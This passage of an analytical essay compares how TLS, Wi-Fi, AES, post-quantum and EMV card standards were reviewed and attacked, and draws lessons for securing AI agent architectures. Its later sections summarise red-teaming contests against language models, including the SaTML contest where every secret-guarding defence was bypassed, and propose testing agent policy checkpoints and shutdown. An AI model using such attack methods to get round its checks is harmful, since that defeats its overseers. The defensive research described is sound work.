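With TLS, ten to nineteen years could pass between a warning and the attack that made people act on it, whereas the invented example ends when somebody finds the flaw. Phillip Rogaway objected in 1995 to the kind of starting values that the BEAST attack later exploited, but the IETF still put them into TLS 1.0 in 1999. Although TLS 1.1 removed them in 2006, browsers and websites were still using TLS 1.0 when BEAST appeared in 2011.

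The padding problem shows how a simple repair can fail. In 2002, Serge Vaudenay showed that an attacker could decrypt messages by watching how a server reacted to incorrect padding, the filler that brings a message up to a fixed length. The IETF's working group told programmers to make the server take about the same time whether or not the padding was correct. The group knew that a tiny difference remained but thought nobody could use it. Lucky 13 later exploited that difference. The full repair took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS software.

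The BEAST attack led many websites to switch to RC4, a cipher that already had known statistical weaknesses. Van der Merwe and her colleagues used those weaknesses to recover passwords. When the IETF banned RC4 from TLS in March 2015, the cipher still protected more than 30% of the connections in one survey.

Van der Merwe concludes that people in the TLS community seemed to need a working attack before they would adopt a safer design. Few academic researchers had taken part in the drafting, the tools for analysing such a complicated protocol were immature, and the early attacks looked impractical. Researchers also gained the most by breaking a protocol that millions of people already used. She and Kenneth Paterson call this reactive process "design-release-break-patch".

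### TLS 1.3 and its analysts

The IETF began drafting TLS 1.3 in the spring of 2014, and this time it invited researchers to attack the drafts. Van der Merwe describes this as a proactive process of "design-break-fix-release". *It Takes a Village* (2025) counts 28 drafts before the design was final.

Cas Cremers, van der Merwe and two colleagues modelled draft 10 in Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of messages, including forged and replayed ones, that violates a stated security goal. Draft 10 passed. The group then added a feature planned for the next draft, which let a server ask for the user's identity after the connection had started, and found that an attacker could impersonate the user. They told the IETF, and draft 11 introduced the feature with the flaw fixed. If they had found the flaw after publication, every browser and website would have needed an update.

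Researchers both checked and influenced the design. Hugo Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee had designed a simpler protocol, OPTLS, with a security analysis, and the working group built much of it into draft 7. The group also separated the step that agrees on keys from the step that encrypts data, which made proofs easier, and dropped compression, RC4 and other troublesome options. In the invented example, this corresponds to raising each reviewer's 2%.

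The "TLS Ready or Not?" workshop brought analysts and the working group together in February 2016, while the group could still change the protocol. Researchers published in leading venues without waiting for a released product to break. Most of these papers reported that the drafts were secure, a kind of result that had received less attention in the earlier period.

The process was slow, and van der Merwe notes that each large revision in effect produced a new protocol, so an analysis could go out of date within months. The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, more than four years after drafting started. The Model Context Protocol went through three versions in its first seven months, too fast for analysts who needed half a year for each.

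Earlier security proofs for TLS 1.3 did not rule out an attack called Selfie, which Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described in 2019. The attacker sends a computer's own messages back to it, so that it opens a connection with itself while believing it has reached a partner. Selfie works only where two computers share a key in advance and either can start the connection, an arrangement those proofs had not covered. It is a much narrower problem than the attacks on older versions of TLS.

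Van der Merwe took part in this work, so she has some interest in calling it a success, but the drafts and the changes to them are public. Her account is also hard to reconcile with the simple argument for a single standard. TLS was the single standard for web encryption both when researchers paid it little attention and when they were examining TLS 1.3, so that status cannot explain why they examined TLS 1.3 much more closely.

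### Wi-Fi behind closed doors

Two organisations shape Wi-Fi security. The IEEE, a professional society for engineers, writes the technical standard, 802.11. The Wi-Fi Alliance, a consortium of companies, certifies products under names such as WPA2.

The first Wi-Fi security design, WEP, came out in 1999. It encrypted each packet with RC4, using a key that combined a secret shared by everyone on the network with a short number sent unencrypted. In 2001, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir showed that some of those numbers revealed information about the secret, so an attacker who recorded enough traffic could calculate it. Vanhoef and Ronen, in *Dragonblood*, date WEP's withdrawal to 2004, the year its lasting replacement, WPA2, appeared.

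The most serious flaw in WPA2 lasted 13 years. A device joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point. When it receives the third, it installs the encryption key and starts numbering its packets from zero. The encryption is safe only if no number repeats under the same key. In the KRACK attack of 2017, the attacker blocks the device's reply to the third message, so the access point sends that message again. The device then reinstalls the key and restarts its numbering from zero, and the attacker can use the repeated numbers to decrypt traffic.

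By then WPA2 protected nearly every modern Wi-Fi network, but it had received less review than its wide use would suggest. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains why in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017). The IEEE drafted its standards in private meetings, and researchers could download them free only after six months, which he estimates is about as long as manufacturers take to build a new standard into their hardware. The text also didn't precisely describe the handshake's possible states, so programmers had to work from pseudocode scattered through the document, and that pseudocode led to the vulnerable behaviour.

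In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Other researchers had proved that the encryption is secure as long as no packet number repeats. Green thinks both proofs are sound, but apparently nobody had checked whether the handshake could cause a packet number to repeat. More reviewers would have missed this too if each had studied only the handshake or only the encryption.

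Mathy Vanhoef made the discovery partly by chance, while rereading the public Wi-Fi code of the OpenBSD operating system to put off the last corrections to another paper. He had read that code many times before he noticed the call that installs the key. The open code made it possible to find a flaw in a closed standard, though only after 13 years. Windows and Apple's iOS escaped this form of the attack because they rejected the repeated message. Vanhoef and his co-author Frank Piessens then examined the rest of 802.11 and in 2018 reported more vulnerable handshakes and a way around the official fix.

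WPA3, which the Wi-Fi Alliance introduced in 2018, relies on Dragonfly, a handshake that Dan Harkins designed in 2008 and the IEEE added to 802.11 in 2011. Dragonfly uses trial and error to turn the network's password and the two devices' hardware addresses into a point on a mathematical curve. The number of attempts depends on these inputs, so an attacker who can observe how long the attempts take, or how they use the processor's memory, learns something about the password. By imitating many devices with different addresses, the attacker learns enough to test guesses without contacting the network again. Vanhoef and Ronen could test ten billion passwords this way for less than a dollar of rented computing.

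Dragonblood described attacks on WPA3's Dragonfly handshake in 2019, a year after WPA3 came out and eight years after Dragonfly entered the Wi-Fi standard. Few people had much reason to attack Dragonfly before WPA3 made it compulsory, which probably explains some of the delay. Dragonfly also supports many curves and groups, which makes a full analysis harder. A formal proof already existed for a close variant, but it did not cover timing leaks.

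Vanhoef and Ronen believe a more open process would have avoided these weaknesses, but their own history of Dragonfly suggests that a closed process was only part of the problem. Years earlier, reviewers in an IETF research group had examined a variant of Dragonfly and suggested leaving the addresses out of the password calculation, which Vanhoef and Ronen say would have prevented most of their attacks. The reviewers made the suggestion on public mailing lists, where the designers could have read it, but nobody had to answer it before WPA3 went on sale.

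The Wi-Fi Alliance also wrote its security advice for manufacturers in private. It declared one family of curves safe, but Vanhoef and Ronen found that patched products using those curves still leaked information. The standard matched what the reviewers had asked for only after a second round of repairs and a redesign that removed the addresses. Vanhoef and Ronen still consider WPA3 an improvement on WPA2.

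### Why researchers examined one and not the other

A company deciding whether to rely on a shared agent protocol should therefore consider how it was analyzed before release, as well as how many others use it. TLS 1.3 had freely available drafts, analysts who studied them before release, and conferences that rewarded this work. WPA2 had none of these while the IEEE was writing it, though it went on to more than a decade of near-universal use. TLS 1.2 falls in between, because its text was open but most of the serious analysis came after publication, when every repair had to work with old software.

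Being the only standard did help once those conditions were in place. Van der Merwe credits researchers' growing appreciation of TLS's importance, and so many teams probably would not have spent years on one of four competing web protocols. Competition also helped, because Google's own faster protocol, QUIC, put pressure on the IETF to make TLS 1.3 faster. The IETF's later version of QUIC uses TLS 1.3 for its security.

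Publishing a draft openly does not guarantee that readers will understand its effect on security. In a 2025 talk criticizing standards bodies, the security researcher Peter Gutmann pointed to a proposed TLS extension from 2008 and 2009 that made the two sides of a connection exchange more random data. The extra data seemed harmless but made it easier to exploit Dual EC, a random number generator in which the US National Security Agency is widely believed to have planted a backdoor. The draft was public, but researchers did not publicly connect it to Dual EC until around 2014. The IETF never adopted the extension.

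Among the agent documents, the CAEP interoperability profile comes closest to the TLS 1.3 process, since its working group revised the draft after public comments. Agent Baseline also appeared as a draft with a comment period, but two months of comments on a list of 35 controls is a much weaker test than the Tamarin analysis of TLS, because a list makes no exact claim that a program can try to disprove. The Blueprint makes no such claim either. A reviewer can point out that its support-agent scenario allows too much database access, but can't attack the design until somebody builds it.

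Having several agent designs may reduce the scrutiny each one gets by less than the 100-reviewer example suggests. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences in one project, because methods that worked against one also worked against others of the same kind. A tool for attacking the Blueprint's gateways would probably need only modest changes to work on NVIDIA's or ServiceNow's. Where methods carry over like this, each of four designs benefits from more than a quarter of the reviewers' work. Formal proofs carry over less easily, as the analysts of TLS 1.3 found each time the draft changed.

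Agent protocols can get some of the same scrutiny without the whole industry agreeing on one architecture. A standards group can publish drafts free of charge, give analysts time to study them before products depend on them, pay for attacks on test systems, and answer each criticism in writing.

### When AI does the reviewing

AI may make expert attention less scarce. On 8 November 2026, *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported two results by Google DeepMind's AI agents on 1024-bit RSA. RSA is an old method for encryption and digital signatures, and its 1024-bit key size has been retired. Specialists supervised the agents, and researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria took part.

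The main result is that the fixed data software adds to a message before signing it no longer prevents forgery if an attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. The new attack is 1,600 times better than the best previous one, though the article's opening wrongly applies that figure to the speed of finding weaknesses. The agents also found a way to break many keys of the same size together, which cuts the average cost of breaking each further 1024-bit key by a factor of 30.

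Neither result threatens the keys of 2048 bits or more that banks and messaging services use now. The results are still remarkable because RSA dates from the 1970s and few methods have had more expert attention, yet decades of human study had left a large improvement undiscovered.

A few months earlier, AI had contributed to the kind of review that helped TLS 1.3. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how a company researcher working with its model Mythos Preview developed a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. HAWK was still a candidate in a NIST contest, so the weakness was found before governments and companies had built HAWK into their systems.

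On 30 November, Anthropic said that an algorithm it had developed lowered its "long-term confidence" in two established standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and independent cryptographers saw no practical threat to current systems. But The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that Steven Murdoch of University College London saw credible claims that the result could affect a whole family of methods with "no obvious replacement". AI also found a weakness in HAWK, but that design was at an earlier stage, so the weakness was much easier to act on.

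Suppose AI increased the number of reviewers in the invented example from 100 to 1,000. Even if they were split over four standards, they would have a 99.4% chance of finding each flaw, so concentrating them on a single standard would have almost no advantage.

That calculation assumes the reviewers are independent, and a thousand copies of one model are not. If the model tends to check a handshake and an encryption method separately, as human experts did with WPA2, every copy may overlook how the two interact. Similarly, when CAISI repeated its attacks on one agent, the later attempts helped much less than independent ones would have. Using models from several developers, along with provers like Tamarin and some human specialists, would help more than running one model longer.

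People also have to judge the models' findings. In the days before Anthropic's announcement, rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into them, though no company had claimed to have done so. Researchers had meanwhile formed a Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess claimed breaks, which suggests they expect more claims than the usual channels can handle. An organisation with two volunteers maintaining a minor agent protocol could receive 50 plausible reports in a week and have no way to tell which are serious.

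This would be a new form of the shortage, and it could favour shared standards again, because one well-staffed group can check and repair flaws better than four small ones. The history of TLS gives some support to this. Rogaway identified the weakness in 1995, 16 years before the BEAST attack exploited it, and faster warnings would have done little for users while their browsers and websites kept running TLS 1.0.

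## Competition between designs before a standard is chosen

An open contest lets an industry compare several designs and still end up with one standard. Teams submit their designs, anyone may attack them for a fixed period, and an organiser picks a winner before products depend on any of them. In the example with 100 reviewers, the reviewers would start out spread over all the entries and move to the remaining ones after each round of elimination. Encryption has the longest record of such contests, and the US government ran most of the important ones.

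### DES and its unpublished reasons

In the early 1970s, NIST's predecessor publicly asked for an encryption algorithm, and IBM's proposal became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA) had advised on the design, and IBM published the algorithm but not the reasons for its design. According to *The Twofish Encryption Algorithm* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998), some cryptographers wondered whether the NSA had added a trap door that would let it read encrypted messages.

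Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, answered 17 years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He explains that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974 and chose DES's internal tables to resist it. In this attack, someone encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way and uses the differences in the results to work out the key. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

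Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis and published it around 1990. DES held up well because the attack needed an impractical number of messages. They also found, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, that almost any change to the structure of DES would have made it much weaker. The secret reasons for the design were therefore good ones, but for more than 15 years outsiders couldn't tell whether it was careful or sabotaged, and designers elsewhere couldn't use what IBM knew.

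Publishing a design lets critics find its flaws, but it does not ensure that anyone acts on their objections. DES's real weakness was its 56-bit key, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman said from the start was too short. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in 56 hours by trying one after another, but NIST did not withdraw the standard until 2005.

### How the AES contest worked

Smid (2021), who led the work at NIST, describes in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* how the agency came to hold a contest to replace DES. In the 1990s, the government had promoted a classified cipher, SKIPJACK, and a system that kept copies of users' keys for law enforcement. It asked five experts to vouch for the cipher, but this changed few minds, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the key system. NIST concluded that a government design would struggle to win acceptance.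 It also had no money to pay outside researchers, so it offered prestige to the winner and interesting ciphers for everyone else to attack and write papers about.

NIST announced the plan in January 1997, took public comments on the criteria, and published the final rules that September. Every entry had to encrypt 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Participants at a public workshop had pressed for the 128-bit and 256-bit keys, so nobody could accuse the government of choosing a short key again. Teams had to supply working code and their own analysis of known attacks, and agree to let everyone use their design free of charge if it won. Security counted most, followed by cost (including speed, memory use and licensing), then flexibility and simplicity.

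NIST received 21 submissions, 15 of them complete. After it published the complete ones in August 1998, the teams began trying to break one another's designs. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists attacks on the designs, several of them by rival designers.

| Candidate | Weakness | Who reported it | Their own entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FROG | About one key in a billion was open to attack | David Wagner, Niels Ferguson, Bruce Schneier | Twofish |
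| LOKI97 | An attack that needed about 2^56 messages | Lars Knudsen, Vincent Rijmen | DEAL and Serpent (Knudsen), Rijndael (Rijmen) |
| MAGENTA | An attack that needed about 2^64 chosen messages | Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov, Niels Ferguson | Serpent (Biham), Twofish (Ferguson) |
| SAFER+ | Two attacks on the version with 256-bit keys | John Kelsey, Bruce Schneier, David Wagner | Twofish |

A competitor has good reason to look for flaws in rival designs, and equally good reason to exaggerate them. But an attack on a cipher is a mathematical claim that others can check, and NIST itself confirmed the attacks on LOKI97 and MAGENTA. Other researchers also found weaknesses in DEAL, Knudsen's own cipher.

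In August 1999, NIST reduced the field to five candidates: Serpent, Twofish, MARS from IBM, RC6 from RSA Laboratories, and Rijndael from the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It allowed only small changes between rounds. CRYPTON's designers offered a repaired version, but NIST turned it down because reviewers would have had to start again. The analysts of TLS 1.3 had no such protection, so each new draft could make their work out of date.

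Nobody broke any of the finalists. These ciphers repeat a scrambling step over several rounds, and attackers had broken only versions with fewer rounds than the full design. The judges therefore compared how many rounds each design had beyond those that attackers could break. Serpent's designers had used twice as many rounds as they thought necessary. At the last conference, in April 2000, a moderator asked a designer of each finalist which cipher they would choose other than their own. Rijmen, who co-designed Rijndael, chose RC6. The other four chose Rijndael, provided that it got at least 18 rounds. Its versions had between 10 and 14.

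On 2 October 2000, NIST announced that it had selected Rijndael without changing its number of rounds. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) became official at the end of 2001, almost five years after NIST first announced the effort to develop it.

NIST had also considered choosing more than one winner. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, describe the arguments for and against. If products included several ciphers, users could switch when one was broken. Manufacturers replied that customers would expect every product to support all of them, which would raise costs and expose manufacturers to more patent claims. They argued that even an official backup would become compulsory in practice. Most people at the April conference wanted a single winner, and NIST agreed, partly because Triple DES, a slower cipher that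 applies DES three times, would remain available.

### What the judges missed

No practical attack on the full AES cipher is known, but the software that runs it has had security flaws. Bernstein (2024) points out in *Cryptographic competitions* that many programs speed up AES by looking up values in tables, and that the time a lookup takes can depend on the secret key. During the AES competition, NIST wrongly accepted that table lookups were not vulnerable to timing attacks, and this mistake still causes security problems.

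Bernstein also thinks speed counted for more than NIST admitted. NIST credited Serpent with a "high" security margin and Rijndael with an "adequate" one, and its only complaints about Serpent concerned performance. The speed measurements were also unreliable. In NIST's tests on one Intel processor, CRYPTON needed 669 clock cycles to encrypt a block and Rijndael needed 809. The Twofish team's measurements on the same processor reversed the order, with 345 for CRYPTON and 291 for Rijndael. A cipher's speed depended heavily on who had written the program, so a good design could lose because no skilled programmer had optimized it in time.

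Bernstein has organised one such contest and entered others. He says he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without a contest, and he doesn't conclude that contests are a bad idea.

### Rainbow, SIKE and the case for a spare

In 2016, NIST invited entries for a contest to replace public-key methods that a large quantum computer could break. It accepted 69 candidates the following year. This time it intended to standardise several. By 2020 it had narrowed the field to seven finalists and eight alternates.

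Two of those 15 were broken in 2022. Rainbow, one of three finalists for digital signatures, was based on a design published in 2005. In February, the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could recover a secret key for its smallest proposed version in a weekend. SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, was an alternate that NIST had moved into a fourth round at the start of July. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack relied on a theorem in pure geometry that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997, well before SIKE was designed.

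The breaking of SIKE and Rainbow was partly a success for the contest, since neither method was a standard yet and few products relied on them. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in web traffic in 2019, they combined it with a conventional method, so an attacker had to break both. Luck also played a part, because Rainbow could have become a standard if NIST had made its final choice when it named the finalists in July 2020. In five years of public review, nobody had applied an already published theorem to SIKE, so a design that survives a contest may be secure only against the methods its reviewers know.

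Having several standards therefore protects users only if the standards don't share a weakness. In 2022, NIST chose one method for agreeing on keys and three for signatures, and most of them relied on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 2025, it added HQC, which relies on different mathematics, as a reserve for agreeing on keys. NIST had refused to name a reserve for AES, but at that time it could fall back on Triple DES, and researchers had studied ciphers of that kind for longer. Keeping a spare can also create risks, as the PCT code that Microsoft left in Windows showed.

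NIST is still running a competition for additional post-quantum signature algorithms. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, FAEST, HAWK, MAYO, MQOM, QR-UOV, SDitH, SNOVA, SQIsign and UOV advanced to the third round, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round* (2026). Any winners will supplement the existing signature standards, not replace them (NIST, 2026). The third round should last about two years, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026). The nine candidates come from four mathematical families, and only HAWK uses lattices, according to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026), which describes the aim as "cryptographic insurance".

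The insurance would be useful if Anthropic's November result turned out to affect a whole family of methods, as Steven Murdoch thought possible. NIST wants results like the AI-assisted attack on HAWK while the candidates are still under review. Liu's (2025) NIST reminder about round 2 of "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography" encouraged people to attack the candidates and look for errors in their security proofs.

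### IPsec and the complaint against committees

The best-known argument for contests comes from *A Cryptographic Evaluation of IPsec* (Ferguson and Schneier, 2003), a review of the IETF's protocol for encrypting internet traffic between computers or whole offices. The NSA requested the review, according to O'Reilly's *Report on IPSec*. Ferguson and Schneier found serious weaknesses in every major component of IPsec but still thought it the best protocol of its kind.

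They mainly blamed its complexity. IPsec had two modes and two protocols with overlapping functions, so two computers that only needed to authenticate their messages could do it in four ways. A system with n options, each with two settings, has n(n−1)/2 pairs of options that might interact badly and 2^n configurations. Ten options give 45 pairs and 1,024 configurations, too many for a reviewer to examine.

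Ferguson and Schneier thought committees produce such systems because they add options to satisfy each faction. They suggested the AES process as an alternative, in which small groups each write a complete proposal and the organiser may pick only one. They also imagined AES designed by a committee, which would have combined pieces from seven of the candidates and made further changes "until everybody is equally unhappy", leaving a result that nobody had analysed properly.

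They weren't neutral, since both had helped design Twofish, one of the five AES finalists when they wrote the comparison. They were also comparing unlike things. A cipher does one job, but IPsec had to work with existing networks, several kinds of device and many kinds of traffic.

O'Reilly reports that the working group's responses ranged from anger to agreement. Defenders answered that the overlapping options were not equivalent. For example, a gateway that encrypts traffic for a whole office must use tunnel mode, while two computers communicating directly seldom need it. Others accepted part of the criticism. In *IPsec Properties*, Krywaniuk (2001) agreed that IPsec lacked clearly stated goals and showed signs of design by committee. In 2005, the IETF replaced eight ways of starting a key exchange with one and made the separate authentication protocol optional.

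The IPsec committee made a better choice than its critics about the order of encryption and authentication. IPsec encrypts a message and then authenticates the result. Ferguson and Schneier called this the wrong order and pointed to SSL, which authenticates first. Padding attacks on TLS, including Lucky 13, later exploited the order SSL had used.

People still argued about IPsec nearly 20 years later. In an exchange in *IKE/ISAKMP/IPsec complexity by design* (Simpson, 2018), Paul Wouters, who works on IPsec software, claimed that nobody had broken IPsec's protocols in 25 years, unlike TLS. Simpson, one of the original designers, disputed this. He also said that a handful of people, not a committee, had created IPsec, and that a later change had weakened it. Lecture slides by Steven Bellovin mention other constraints, such as American export controls and the designers' limited knowledge of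 cryptography.

The IPsec case is good evidence that options accumulate when nobody has the authority to refuse them. It is weaker evidence that only a contest can prevent this, because an IETF working group later produced TLS 1.3 without one, by removing options and inviting analysts to review the design before release.

### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Parallel attempts help because the expected quality of the best design rises with the number of teams. Suppose n teams work independently, and each design's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that all n designs score below x is x^n, so the expected score of the best one is n/(n+1).

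| Number of designs | Expected score of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.94 |

A second design adds 0.17, while a sixteenth would add less than 0.004, so most of the benefit comes from having a few designs instead of one.

The calculation assumes that the judge always recognises the best design, which is the hard part in security. If the judge finds it only half the time and otherwise picks at random, 15 designs give an expected score of 0.72, compared with 0.75 for three designs and a perfect judge. Spending money on better tests may therefore do more good than spending it on attracting more entries.

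The designs must also be independent. If five companies copy the same architecture, the expected score of the best design stays at 0.5. Good engineers are scarce, so 15 teams may each do worse work than three would. A committee could also beat the best entry by combining the strongest parts of several, although Ferguson and Schneier would expect the opposite.

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares ways for an industry to agree on a standard. In its model, two companies prefer different standards, but both would rather share one than be incompatible. In a committee, they negotiate before either commits. In a market, each can commit on its own at any time. This leads to a shared standard if one moves first and the other follows, but if both move at once, they are stuck with two.

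The committee takes longer but is more likely to reach agreement, and Farrell and Saloner found that it does better overall even after accounting for the delay. A mixed system, in which the companies negotiate but either can commit on its own, does better still. The more agreement matters compared with getting one's own choice, the more the mixed system behaves like a committee.

The agent industry resembles the mixture, since Okta published its own blueprint before it brought in other companies. The model helps predict how quickly such companies will agree, but it is little help in predicting whether they will agree on something secure, because it assumes both standards are equally safe and leaves out the customers who might lose their data. The judge in the AES competition had no entry of its own, and the NSA decided not to submit one.

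Companies can also agree on a standard too early. In *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (2014), Luís Cabral and David Salant analysed companies whose technology is still improving. Once they share a standard, each benefits from improvements that another has paid for, so each has less reason to pay for its own. Two incompatible standards can then be better for a while, because a company that improves its standard gains an advantage over its rival.

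Their argument assumes that companies pay for improvements and that the improvements spread freely to everyone who shares the standard. Both assumptions hold fairly well for a document such as the Blueprint. If Docker paid for tests that exposed a flaw in it, Docker's competitors would benefit just as much. The assumptions hold less well for products built to a standard, since a company can keep a better detector to itself. They also hold less well for academic attacks, since breaking a widely used standard earns a researcher recognition. Ronald Rivest, one of RC6's designers, didn't want to rely on that incentive alone, and at the last AES conference he suggested that NIST encourage more analysis after choosing the winner.

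### Could agent architectures compete this way?

The AES entries were easy to compare because they all used the same block and key sizes, so anyone could swap one for another and run the same tests. An agent architecture has no such fixed interface. A company has to turn the Blueprint into gateways, a directory and hundreds of policies, and two companies that followed it could give the support agent very different access to the customer table. If attackers stole the table from one of them, it would be hard to tell whether the Blueprint or the company's settings were at fault.

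The criteria are also less precise. An architecture could do well on strength but badly on adoption if few companies can afford to run it. It also has to let the agent do its work, since an agent that refused every request would be secure but useless. The result would not last as long, either. Choosing AES took almost five years, and it has lasted for decades, whereas Kurakin and colleagues found that the same agent resisted fewer attacks when a stronger model attacked it.

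Several existing tests come closer to a contest between designs, but their entries are narrower. AgentDojo lets researchers compare defences on the same tasks. The public competition with 464 attackers compared 13 models, not the systems around them. Microsoft and its partners ran LLMail-Inject, in which 839 people sent more than 200,000 different attacks to an email assistant protected by several defences. The organisers chose those defences, so designers were not competing with each other.

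The nearest equivalent to the AES competition was probably one held in 2024 at SaTML, a machine-learning security conference. Teams first submitted defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret. Each defence had to consist of added instructions and two filters for the model's answers. The teams then attacked one another's entries in more than 137,000 conversations and got past every defence at least once. The fixed form made the entries comparable, but it also limited them to the kind of protection that fares worst against a determined attacker. The model also had no tools to misuse.

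Organisers could run the same kind of contest for parts of an architecture that do have a clear interface. A policy checkpoint, for example, receives a proposed tool call, the agent's identity and the task, then allows the call, refuses it or asks for human approval. Progent, Conseca and CaMeL could all enter in some form. Every team would protect the same support desk, running on the same model, and rival teams would write the tickets. Judges would count stolen customer records and correctly answered tickets. To test shutdown, they could measure the seconds between a warning and the database refusing the agent's next query.

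The speed tests in the AES contest suggest another rule, that someone unconnected to the designers should also have to install each entry in a day or two, using only its published instructions. A team that sets up its own checkpoint will make it look better than an ordinary company could. This rule would matter most to organisations with a single IT employee. CAISI could be the judge, since it has experience attacking agents and sells no products.

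Finding entrants might be harder. A university team loses little when a rival breaks its checkpoint, but a company that sells one could lose customers. IBM and RSA Laboratories took a similar risk when they entered the AES competition, but they submitted designs rather than products their customers already relied on. Researchers would probably submit the first entries, and the large vendors might join only if buyers started asking for the results.

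## Competition between standards and between auditors

A contest like the one for AES ends with a winner, but rival designs can also stay in use together for decades. Contactless payment cards are the closest thing to a natural experiment on this kind of rivalry, because the same shops, terminals and banks handle cards from several brands, each with its own protocol.

### One card standard with six protocols

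EMV (Europay, Mastercard and Visa) is the global standard for chip cards. EMVCo, a consortium of American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa, maintains it. Most of these companies merged their security rules for shops into PCI DSS, but all six kept separate protocols for contactless payment, which EMV calls kernels. *SoK* (Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on the kernels, puts the whole contactless specification at more than 2,500 pages.

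A contactless card can prove that it is genuine in two ways. It can compute a code from a secret key it shares with its issuing bank, and only that bank can check the code. It can also produce a signature that the shop's terminal can check by itself. Each proof covers only some of a payment's details, and which details it covers depends on the kernel.

In *The EMV Standard*, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2020) modelled the Visa and Mastercard kernels in Tamarin, the program also used to analyse TLS 1.3. Building the model took more than six months. They tested three properties. First, the bank should never decline a payment the terminal has accepted. Second, the terminal should accept a payment only if it agrees with the card, and with the bank for online payments, on the details, including how the shopper proved their identity. Third, the bank should accept a payment only if it agrees with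 the card and the terminal on the same details.

| Configuration | Bank honours accepted payments | Terminal can trust the details | Bank can trust the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa without signature, low or high value | Yes | No | No |
| Visa with signature, low value | No | No | Yes |
| Visa with signature, high value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mastercard with older signatures, low value | No | No | Yes |
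| Mastercard with older signatures, high value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mastercard with newest signature, any value | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The low-value failures in the rows with signatures do limited harm. A criminal can alter the code on its way to an offline terminal and leave with the goods, and the bank later declines the payment to the shop. The amounts are small, and the criminal's own bank would eventually notice.

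The high-value Visa payment without a signature is far more serious. In each payment, the card sends the terminal a short message about how the shopper should prove their identity, and without the signature, nothing protects this message. A thief can hold one phone near a stolen card and another near the terminal, and relay the messages between them over Wi-Fi. An app changes two bits in transit, one to indicate that the terminal needs no PIN and the other that the shopper has already unlocked a phone with a fingerprint or face. The bank receives a valid code and approves the payment. Basin and colleagues paid about $190 this way in a staffed shop with one of their own cards.

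The same trick fails against the Mastercard kernel because the card's code covers the equivalent field, so the bank would notice the change. Visa had a secure configuration, but none of the more than ten live terminals the researchers tried used it. Mastercard's most common configuration was one of the secure ones.

Basin and colleagues proposed that terminals always request and check Visa's signature, and that they send every payment to the bank for approval. They verified in Tamarin that these changes would stop both attacks. The changes would require new terminal software but no new cards. They told Visa in April 2020, but more than a year later The Record's *Academics bypass PINs for Mastercard and Maestro contactless payments* reported that Visa appeared not to have dealt with the problem.

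Visa's kernel had another weakness. In *Zombie Cards Back Online*, Anwar, DeCunha and Raza (2026) used a similar pair of phones to change the expiry date that an expired card sends to the terminal. Visa's signature doesn't cover that date, so the signature stays valid. They made a $100 payment with an expired Visa card at a real terminal, while the Mastercard, American Express and Discover kernels all rejected the altered date. Some banks approved the revived cards, but others declined them and asked for the replacement card. The researchers reported the attack to Visa in May and December 2025, and Visa's testers were still trying to reproduce it when the paper came out.

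The 2020 fix would probably not have prevented this attack, because the model did not include the expiry date among the details the parties must agree on.

Competition between the brands did not push the weaker kernel out. Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2021) report in *Card Brand Mixup Attack* that Visa had more than 3.3 billion cards in circulation and Mastercard over 2 billion. Shoppers don't choose a card for its kernel, and few know that kernels exist. The brands compete on things shoppers and shops notice, such as speed. Visa designed its kernel to exchange fewer messages so the customer can take the card away sooner. Hofmeier and colleagues add that a payment company may do better by letting some fraudulent payments through than by turning away honest customers.

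The comparison is limited because researchers have concentrated on Visa and Mastercard, so the other four kernels may have flaws that nobody has looked for. The studies also count successful attacks in tests, not thefts. They still show that two protocols with the same purpose, in the same market, can differ greatly in security for years without the difference affecting who uses them.

### Using a Mastercard as a Visa card

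Separate protocols might limit the damage from a flaw, but they don't always. The brand mixup attack of 2021 showed that a flaw in Visa's kernel can also affect Mastercard holders.

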